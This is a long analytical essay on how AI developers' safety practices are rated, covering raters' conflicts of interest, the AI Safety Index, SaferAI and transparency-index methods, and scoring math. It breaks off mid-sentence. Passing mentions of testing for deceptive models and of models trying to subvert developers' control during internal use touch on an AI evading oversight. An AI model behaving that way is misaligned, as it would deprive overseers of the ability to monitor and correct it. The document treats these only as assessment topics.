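# Rating AI developers' safety practices when the raters have interests of their own

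## What an assessment of safety practices measures

An assessment of an AI developer's safety practices measures how well the company guards against the harm its models could do. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), users, policymakers, investors and insurers want such assessments because they need a way to check that the safeguards a company has promised exist.

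An assessment of safety practices measures the company's conduct rather than its model's behaviour. If a chatbot sometimes gives out dangerous instructions, the assessment covers whether the company looked for that fault before launch, gave its testers enough time and held the launch back when they found something. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives the examples of whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it runs a model and what the company does when it sees something worrying.

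Such practices include testing before release, keeping thieves and saboteurs away from the model and users' data, and telling an authority or the public when something has gone wrong. Another is giving someone in the company binding authority to stop a release. It is hard to establish from outside whether anyone has that authority. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, the assessors could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

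Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from their models. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask two separate questions about these documents, whether the framework would keep risk to an acceptable level if the company followed it, and whether the company will follow it. Anyone can begin to answer the first question by reading the framework, but answering the second also requires evidence of what the company does in practice.

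### Who can see a practice

Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from users' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reports. Work inside the company produces none of these, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that outsiders get information about internally used systems only when the developer chooses to disclose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what developers know and others mostly do not: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests.

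Law narrows the gap a little. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act within 72 hours, but Kwon and Casper find no independent verification in either statute, so regulators still rely on the developer's own account. Whistleblowers are the main source of information that companies don't choose to release, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives them a large role for that reason. But they are also insiders, and may have a lot to lose by speaking out.

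Outside assessors can work inside an AI developer, but under conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Critics found the terms much tighter than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes a further condition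 that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Most people with access to a developer's safety practices also have a stake in how those practices are rated. An organiser who excluded every rater with something to gain would avoid conflicts of interest but have very little evidence to use. Brundage and colleagues describe the same trade-off between company statements and third-party assessments.

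### Four reasons to disagree about Alder

Suppose four groups score Alder, an invented developer, from 0 to 100 on one criterion, testing before release. The average score is 80 from Alder's own staff (the insiders), 70 from auditors whom Alder pays, 60 from users of its models, and 35 from affected groups, meaning people who bear the consequences of the models whether or not they use them. The unweighted mean of these four averages is (80 + 70 + 60 + 35) / 4 = 61.25, and the highest and lowest are 45 points apart.

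Part of that spread may come from differences in information. An engineer at Alder sat through six weeks of tests on the latest model and watched her colleagues fix the problems they found. A user knows only that the released model can still be persuaded to do things it should refuse. If the two shared what they knew, their scores would move, probably towards each other. An assessment should not subtract this kind of difference, because it is the reason for asking more than one person. Insiders do not always know more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that independent readers of a company's disclosures can find lapses and weaknesses that the company has overlooked, and Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Affected groups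 may also have seen failures that Alder's test team never heard about.

Raters also differ in their *use of the scale*. Suppose two auditors read the same file of test results and agree about every line. One gives a 70, which to her means a sound job. The other reserves scores above 60 for work he can hardly fault, and gives a 55. Neither is wrong about Alder or misreporting their judgment, so there is no error or bias to remove. But the organiser has to align the two scales before comparing the scores, as one would convert Fahrenheit to Celsius before averaging temperatures. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own A-to-F rubric, where graders may struggle to tell the middle tiers apart and may therefore score inconsistently.

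No conversion can settle a disagreement about *values*. Suppose two raters agree that Alder deserves 90 for its testing for help with biological weapons and 30 for its testing for harm to users in distress. One rater weights the weapons testing three times as heavily as the other kind and gets 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75. The other reverses the weights and gets 45. Their totals differ by 30 points even though they agree on the facts. Alaga and colleagues admit that their criteria are unlikely to matter equally, and the Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers choose their own weights. Averaging the two totals to 60 would hide a choice that readers might prefer to make for themselves, so it is more honest to show both sets of weights.

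The remaining source of disagreement is *interest*, which is anything a rater gains or loses from the rating itself, in money, career, reputation or cause. An Alder employee who holds shares privately thinks the testing is worth 65 but writes 80, because a poor published score could cost him money. A campaigner thinks it is worth 50 but writes 35, because a poor score would help the campaign. Without those stakes, both would give different scores to the same testing. The 15 points that each rater adds or subtracts reflect the rater's interest, and they are the only part of the disagreement that an organiser should try to remove. The organiser should still keep the employee as a rater, because his 65 may rest on better evidence than anyone else's score.

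An interest can distort a rating without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule, and after long enough, people under that pressure may come to believe what they sign. Not every grievance is an interest, however. Someone harmed by Alder's model has evidence about the testing and perhaps firm views about which harms matter most, but neither is a bias unless the person also stands to gain from the score.

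A company's interests can influence raters who have no stake of their own, because the company decides much of what they see. The independent evaluation group METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from several developers, who approved which parts of it METR could disclose. Even a disinterested reader of such a report may therefore form a view from a selection that interested people made. The remedy is better access, or at least a plain statement of what the assessors could not see or publish, since correcting for the reader's bias would not help.

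### From a grade to a claim that can fail

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a C+, based on an average of 2.66 on a scale where an A counts as 4.0. Another panel might prefer a B, but that would only be a second opinion. No event in the following year could prove the C+ wrong, so nobody can learn from events whether the people who gave it tend to be too generous.

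The difficulty remains even when a criterion sounds like a forecast. Under one of Alaga and colleagues' criteria, graders give a letter grade for how likely a company is to comply with its own safety framework. If a D means a 30% chance to one grader and 60% to another, no one can tell from the company's later conduct which grader judged it well.

The solution is to tie the grade to claims that will prove true or false, and to ask each rater how likely each claim is to be true. Examples are "Alder will publish its test results no later than the day it releases its next model" and "Alder will report its next serious incident within the legal deadline." Real assessments have begun to move in this direction. Apollo is organising its work at OpenAI around four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. But such claims don't cover everything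 a grade can, since Alder could publish its results on time after running weak tests. Alaga and colleagues regard the vagueness of their criteria as partly a virtue, because good practice is hard to specify exactly. The claims are therefore best used as a check on the raters, not as a full replacement for the grade.

Once there are probabilities and outcomes, two separate qualities of a rater become measurable. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the claims to which a rater gives 70%, about 70% prove true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to claims that prove false. The *Brier score*, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does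 not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and a score of zero is perfect. The score can also be used as a proper scoring rule, which rewards raters so that one with no other interest does best by stating their true belief.

In a hypothetical example, three people estimate the probability that each of ten claims about a developer is true, and five of the claims prove true. The first person knows nothing about the company and gives every claim 50%. The second, a frank engineer, gives five claims 80% and the other five 20%. Four of the claims she rated at 80% prove true, as does one of those she rated at 20%. The third, a loyal engineer, has the same knowledge and sorts the claims the same way, but adds 20 percentage points to each estimate.

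| Rater | Five likely claims (four true) | Five unlikely claims (one true) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Frank engineer | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Loyal engineer | 100% | 40% | 0.20 |

For the frank engineer, five of the claims contribute 4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² = 0.80, the other five contribute the same, and 1.60 / 10 = 0.16. The newcomer is perfectly calibrated, since half the claims prove true, but has no discrimination. The loyal engineer discriminates as well as the frank engineer but is badly calibrated. She still scores better than the newcomer. The 0.2 that she adds out of loyalty raises her average squared error by 0.2² = 0.04, and an organiser who knew about the 20 points could subtract them and recover the frank engineer's answers exactly.

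Real ratings will be harder to interpret than those in the example. Ten claims are far too few to distinguish a steady bias from bad luck, and few people shade every answer by the same amount. Poor calibration can also have causes other than interest. An engineer with no shares and no fear for her job might give estimates 20 points too high out of optimism. The example still shows why it is useful to measure discrimination and calibration separately, since knowledge mainly affects discrimination and a steady bias from interest harms calibration.

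Alder's four averages, by contrast, fit at least two explanations. In the first, no group's interests affected its ratings. The insiders saw the tests, the other groups saw progressively less, and the best estimate is near 80. In the second, every group would have said 60 if it had nothing at stake, but the insiders' careers and shares added 20 points, the auditors' fees added 10, and the affected groups' cause took off 25, while the users' rating didn't change. Both explanations produce averages of 80, 70, 60 and 35. The plain mean of 61.25 is nearly 19 points too low under the first explanation. Under the second it is almost right, but only by luck, because the biases nearly cancel.

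*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under real-world constraints, treats limited information and experts' strategic behaviour as distinct obstacles to an accurate belief. Whoever has to rate Alder faces both, along with differences of scale and values. Starting with only the four numbers, they have to work out how much of the 45 points comes from what the raters know and how much comes from their interests.

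## How published ratings of AI developers are made, and why they disagree

Several organisations publish ratings of AI developers' practices, as distinct from their models' behaviour. Most of the raters are academics or work for non-profits, so they don't have an employee's stake in a good score, but they depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. Their results sometimes conflict. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute puts Meta well behind.

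### The AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, mainly by how capable their models were, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is a topic on which companies can differ, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. The evidence came from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey that the institute emailed to the companies in April. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey, and the other four companies did not.

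Evidence collection stopped on 3 June 2026, and the institute sent the evidence to a panel of seven reviewers that day. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each domain a single grade from A to F without first scoring its indicators, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight. It published the evidence and a selection of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential.

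Anyone can roughly repeat the last step using the published letter grades. The institute uses the American grade scale, in which a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, and so on down to zero for an F.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Current harms | 9 | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | D- (0.7) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) |
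| Existential safety | 4 | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) | F (0) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B (3.0) | C- (1.7) | D+ (1.3) |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) | D+ (1.3) |
| Average of the letters | | 2.55 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
| Published score | | 2.66 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

For Anthropic, the average is (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55, which is 0.11 below the published 2.66. Rounding the domain scores to letters can explain the gap. The institute seems to round down, since Anthropic received a C+ even though 2.66 is closer to a B-. The averages for the other eight companies are also below their published scores, by 0.06 to 0.31, as one would expect if the institute rounded the domain letters down too.

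Rounding can also make a tiny change look like a trend. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 and a C+ in its previous edition, from December 2025. The new score is 2.28, just under the 2.3 that a C+ requires, so the main table shows a C with a downward arrow. (One passage of the same document still has C+, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C.) If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them moved from a B to a C+, OpenAI's overall score would fall by 0.7 / (4 × 6) = 0.029, which would be enough to explain the lost grade. The panel had also gained a member since December, and the institute had added two indicators.

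Weighting the six domains equally is also a choice. Existential safety, which covers plans for keeping much more capable future systems under control, is every leading company's worst domain. Counting it twice lowers Anthropic's average from 2.55 to (15.3 + 1.3) / 7 = 2.37. Anthropic stays first because no other company has a better letter grade in any domain. The order is less secure further down. Z.ai's published score is 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's is 0.87, but averaging their letter grades puts Alibaba ahead by 0.68 to 0.57, so no conclusion should be drawn from which of the two came fifth.

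Individual grades are confidential, so it is hard to tell how far the reviewers agreed. An A and a D- average to a C+, since (4.0 + 0.7) / 2 = 2.35, and so do two C+ grades. The comments suggest that the reviewers did disagree on some grades. On governance at the lowest-scoring companies, for example, some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

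If the same people grade all nine companies in a domain, a harsh reviewer lowers all nine scores alike and probably doesn't distort the company ranking much. But the harshness also lowers that domain's scores relative to those of other domains, which different people graded. This may partly explain why existential safety was rated the industry's weakest domain, although the gap is large enough that I would be surprised if it were the whole explanation.

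A more serious limit, which the institute itself acknowledges, is that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It can't verify most of what companies claim, so it assumes their official reports are true.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI avoids some of these problems by rating only the text of a company's safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, whereas Alaga and colleagues had only proposed a grading rubric. Most of the 65 criteria come from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological weapon.

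Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a firm promise. The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was, then averaged the scores for four dimensions equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

Twelve companies were each scored on 65 criteria, for 780 scores in total. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed every score, checking the reasoning and whether companies with similar text had received similar marks. The companies' final scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

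These percentages look much worse than a C+, but the two scales have different standards. The SaferAI researchers chose an ideal that they did not expect young companies to meet. Companies could still get partway there, since one that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%.

First place is much less secure here than in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic's scores on the four dimensions are 26, 21, 41 and 49, which average 34.25. OpenAI's are 32, 28, 38 and 35, which average 33.25. If risk identification, the first dimension, is counted twice, Anthropic's average falls to 32.6, just behind OpenAI's 33. Someone who thinks finding risks matters more than governance could reasonably put OpenAI first on the same evidence.

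SaferAI's researchers published the passage they relied on and their reasoning for each of their 780 scores. A company that thinks they misread a sentence can point to it, propose another score and work out the effect on the total. Nobody can do that with a domain grade from the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers don't score the indicators separately.

Both leaders score much better on governance than on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods of analysing AI risk are still in development. That is plausible, but different researchers first scored the two dimensions, and the one who scored governance may simply have been more generous. A check for consistency between companies would not necessarily have caught this.

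Scoring a framework's text also means giving credit for a promise whether or not the company keeps it. The company xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Raters may also give credit for a badly designed promise, since a company can define a danger threshold clearly but set it far too high.

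Ratings may also cover different versions of a company's framework. The study covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised the replacement for weakening the company's promise to pause development. Anthropic's 49% for governance in the study and its B- for safety frameworks in the index therefore concern different documents. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

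### What happens when companies reply

A third rating covers only transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products build on. The indicators include the energy used in training, which outsiders tested the model before release, and how the company protects whistleblowers. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

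The researchers changed how they work with companies between editions. In 2023 they scored ten companies on public information and let them contest the scores before publication. In 2024 they asked companies to write the first report themselves, and 14 did. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of that rise came from companies publishing information they had previously withheld, on about 17 indicators each on average.

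The 2025 edition kept that request, but fewer companies cooperated. Stanford CRFM, which helps run the index, reports in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports on another six companies themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and manually checking everything the agents found. After scoring, they went back to companies to clarify the companies' practices and encourage further disclosure.

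The average score fell to about 41, partly because the researchers had replaced the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. But some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

Companies that take part in a rating tend to score higher. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the reports for the three lowest scorers. In the AI Safety Index, the five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. xAI, which had answered in earlier editions, did not answer in 2026 and fell from fourth to seventh.

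Answering the questions probably raises a company's score, since Wan and colleagues think their scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in. But companies with good practices also have more reason to answer, and reviewers had other complaints about xAI, including weak testing and reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children. Anthropic also scored higher than OpenAI in the 2025 transparency index, even though OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic didn't.

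Relying on what developers disclose matters little for a transparency rating, which is meant to measure disclosure, but it matters a great deal for a rating of safety practice. If Alder has a good testing programme but its press office ignores surveys, its safety rating may be lower even though its testing is no worse.

### Scope, measurement and weight

These ratings disagree most about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They also report scores from AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind ahead, with 2.01 to Meta's 1.32.

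When AI Lab Watch launched, it was unfunded and the work of one person. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean, which is a fair question about all these ratings.

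A similar problem is well studied in finance, where investors buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance from agencies that often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms. The correlation between any two agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rose and fell exactly in step.

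Berg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to what each kind of agency rates. Credit ratings assess the chance that a borrower will default, which is fairly clearly defined, while ESG performance has no agreed definition. Financial reporting standards are also much more mature than ESG reporting standards. Ratings of AI safety practices resemble ESG ratings in both respects.

To find the source of the disagreement, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a total. This let them divide the differences into three parts. *Scope* is disagreement over which attributes to include, *measurement* over how to assess the same attribute, and *weight* over how much each attribute counts.

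The earlier example of Alder illustrates all three. Its weapons testing deserved 90 and its testing for harm to users in distress deserved 30. A rater who covers only the weapons testing gives Alder 90, and one who covers both kinds equally gives it 60. That 30-point difference comes from scope. The rater who counted the weapons testing three times as heavily gave Alder 75, and the 15-point difference from 60 comes from weight. Measurement causes a difference if a fourth rater judges the distress testing by whether Alder fixed the faults it found, and gives that part 50 instead of 30.

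In the ESG ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. This is a little surprising, because people usually argue about weights. It is also discouraging, because agencies could agree on weights quickly, but doing so would leave almost all of the disagreement in place.

Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead over Google DeepMind to the scope of their rating, which covers only the companies' frameworks. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a catastrophe might happen and how the company would monitor its models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave the decision open. The other ratings also cover matters such as safety research, on which Google DeepMind does better. For instance, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% on AI Lab Watch's criterion of planning for dangerous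 capabilities.

Differences in scope can't be the full explanation. The AI Safety Index has a domain just for safety frameworks, built on SaferAI's own indicators, so its scope is nearly the same as SaferAI's. Its reviewers still ranked the two companies in the opposite order, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They either read similar evidence differently, which is a difference in measurement, or weighted the indicators differently. They may also have read newer documents, since both companies had revised their frameworks. Berg and colleagues avoided this last problem by comparing ratings from a single year.

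The order of Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's table depends on how the four dimensions are weighted. Meta scored 23, 27, 20 and 15, and Google DeepMind scored 22, 21, 27 and 12. Without governance, the fourth dimension, each totals 70. If all four are averaged with risk treatment, the third, counted twice, Google DeepMind leads by 21.8 to 21. A one-point lead means very little, and the two frameworks would be better described as about equal. But no reweighting of the six domains in the AI Safety Index would put Meta ahead, because Google DeepMind has a higher letter grade in all of them.

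The same three percentages would be useful for AI ratings, but nobody can calculate them from the published AI Safety Index, because the method of Berg and colleagues needs a score for each category and the institute's reviewers grade whole domains. The ESG percentages should not be applied to AI developers either. With four ratings and about a dozen companies, one odd score could change the result completely.

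Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that gave a firm a high score in one category was likely to give it high scores in the others. This *rater effect*, or halo effect, explained 15% of the variation in category scores after controlling for the firm and the category. Anthropic's lead in five of the six domains of the AI Safety Index might reflect consistently better practices, but it might also partly reflect a general good opinion of Anthropic among reviewers who knew whose evidence they were reading. The confidential grades would help to separate these explanations, which is another reason to publish them, perhaps without names.

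Forcing all raters to use one method would remove the disagreement without making the ratings more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings for this reason. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for firms to manipulate. They also found that the existing ratings, though noisy, contain real information.

### The raters' own ties

These raters have several interests of their own, since an interest can be a cause or a reputation as well as a job. None of them works for a company that it scores.

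Two of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index raise the question of the rater's own interests. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Endorsing the statement is informative, since a company that supports a ban accepts a possible limit on its own business. But a company could test its models very well and still think the ban is a bad idea. The institute's stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so this indicator rewards companies for supporting a position close to the institute's own cause.

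The effect on the scores is small. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, each would make up one sixtieth of the overall grade, and raising one from an F to an A would add 4/60, or about 0.07, to the overall score. That is trivial for Anthropic, but it is seven times the gap between Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

The choice of domains has a larger effect. A sixth of the grade depends on preparing for the loss of control over very advanced AI. Mistral, the French developer that came last, tends to play down that risk, and a company with that view could object that the institute is grading it on a belief it does not share. I think this objection has some force for that domain, but it does not explain Mistral's F for risk assessment or its F in the current harms domain, which includes ordinary safety benchmarks.

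To limit bias, the institute leaves the grading to outside reviewers, whom it says it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also searches for evidence in the same way for every company, prefers original documents to press reports, and asks reviewers to apply absolute standards rather than rank companies against each other. Its survey asks companies about their financial ties to the evaluators who test their models. These measures are sensible, but a reviewer with no financial conflict can still care about the result. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the panel grades companies partly on their positions on regulation. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgement.

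SaferAI has a more direct tie. It helped the technology company G42 write its safety framework, then ranked that framework third of twelve, with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their notes. SaferAI's advice presumably reflected its own view of what a good framework contains, so a framework written with that advice would score well even without favouritism. But G42's score would then partly measure how closely it followed SaferAI's advice, and a rater with no tie to either might have scored it lower. Leaving G42 out would not change the median score of 18%.

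The criteria come largely from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of the study. If companies and regulators adopt the criteria, his work gains influence. Anyone who designs a standard and then applies it has a similar interest. Publishing all 780 judgements is a strong safeguard, because a reader who distrusts the scorers can check each one.

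A conflict of interest arose partway through work on the transparency index. In October 2025, one of its researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google, which the index scores. His colleagues report that all the scores were final before he started, that he did no work on the project afterwards, and that another team member independently reviewed his contributions.

Some of the ratings also share evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety-framework domain and drew on evidence SaferAI had gathered, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a passage in Meta's framework, the institute's reviewers may never have seen it either. So when two of these ratings agree that Anthropic has the best framework, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would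 be if each rater had read the frameworks independently.

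## Choosing raters: what each group knows and stands to gain

The seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index were six academics and the head of a campaign group. None of them worked for an AI developer, audited one, or represented its users or the people its models had harmed. The Future of Life Institute wanted reviewers without conflicts of interest. It acknowledges that its method can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, which they rarely disclose, and may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. Alder's security engineers know what the company spends on security, and almost anyone who works there could say something about its culture.

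An organiser who wants that knowledge has to accept raters with something at stake. Eight groups could each supply part of it. The directions of bias in the table are reasonable guesses, and some of the evidence below goes against guesses like these.

| Group | What it can observe | What it gains or loses from the rating | Likely direction of bias | Who is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Tests, deadlines, internal arguments, how managers treat people who object | Share value, career, friendships, pride in the work | Up, or down for someone in dispute with a manager | Contractors, and anyone afraid to answer |
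| Former staff | The same, until they left | Reputation, a new employer's business, shares they kept | Either way | People who signed agreements not to criticise the company |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract opens to them | Fees, repeat business, a name for rigour | Up | Auditors who refused the company's terms |
| Competitors | What good practice costs and how hard it is, but little of Alder's own work | Sales, recruits, rules that would bind them too | Down on Alder, up on habits they share with it | Small firms |
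| Academics | Published documents and their own tests of released models | Grants, access to models, consulting, a favoured theory | Either way | Researchers outside well-known universities |
| Campaigners | The public record, leaks, members' complaints | Donations, attention, support for a law | Down | Causes that nobody funds |
| Users | The product's everyday behaviour | A tool they rely on, money they have paid | Slightly up among those who stay | People who gave up on the product |
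| Affected groups | Harm after release, sometimes before the company hears of it | Compensation, protection, recognition | Down | People who don't know that a model was involved |

The same event often gives a rater both knowledge of a developer's safety practices and a stake in the rating. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits claiming that chatbots encouraged users who later killed themselves. A family bringing such a case may hold the best record of how the safeguards failed, but it also stands to gain financially if they are found to have been poor.

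### Differences within a group

A poor rating would affect Alder employees differently. An engineer with a lot of shares could lose money. A safety researcher might gain if the board responded to the score by doubling her team. A recruiter may own few shares but would have a harder time hiring.

Public letters give some idea of how much employees' views vary. On 28 July 2026, staff at several AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user's copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Many of them presumably hold shares that could lose value if AI development slowed.

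But signing was less of a sacrifice than it may seem. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, and did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). And a slowdown that applied to every company would not cause any one of them to lose business to its rivals. So the statement is good evidence that many employees worry about the industry, but weak evidence that they would give their own employer a low rating.

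Open letters are better examples of staff criticising their employer. Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* that the signatories expected the company's AI to do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the planet. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating military work, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. These letters show that not every insider will defend the company. But an organiser can't use them to judge what the typical insider thinks, because the people who signed felt strongly and the views of those who didn't sign are unknown.

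Of the 1,134 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", 267 (24%) also withheld their names, even though some of their most senior managers had signed openly. In an earlier letter, covered by The Hill, 13 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns about risk. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. People may stay anonymous for reasons other than fear, but an organiser should assume that some insiders will answer frankly only if nobody can trace the answer to them.

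Former staff no longer need a manager's approval, which makes them attractive raters. But some have signed agreements that still bind them after they leave, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing one that bars a person from disparaging the company. Former staff are also a self-selected group. Suppose 100 people worked on testing at Alder last year and ten have since left. If the 90 who stayed rate the testing 80 on average, as the insiders did, and the ten who left rate it 50, the whole team's average is (90 × 80 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 77. A panel that heard only from the ten who left would be 27 points below that, and one that heard only from current staff would be 3 points above it but might never learn why the ten left. The organiser should therefore ask former staff when and why they left, and should not assume that their average shows what current staff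 really believe.

A rater's job title can be accurate and still leave out an interest. David Krueger sits on the AI Safety Index panel as a professor in Montreal, and he also founded Evitable, a non-profit. In Nolan's article, he calls it "insane" to let AI systems fully take over the design of their successors unless they are clearly aligned with human intentions. He may well be right, and his public position doesn't disqualify him. But a panel that sorted its members only by employer would record him as an academic and leave out that position.

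### How position changes judgement

In the earlier example, an Alder employee thought the testing deserved a 65 but wrote 80 to protect his shares. If interests usually distort ratings this way, the organiser may be able to recover the 65 by making honesty safe or profitable. The problem would be harder if the employee had come to believe that 80 was right.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested which of these happens. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a company's buyer and seller and an agent advising each. Everyone read the same information about the company. The agents first reported to their clients. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of eight professors had given the company. This gave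 agents who had only been exaggerating on their clients' behalf a reason to stop.

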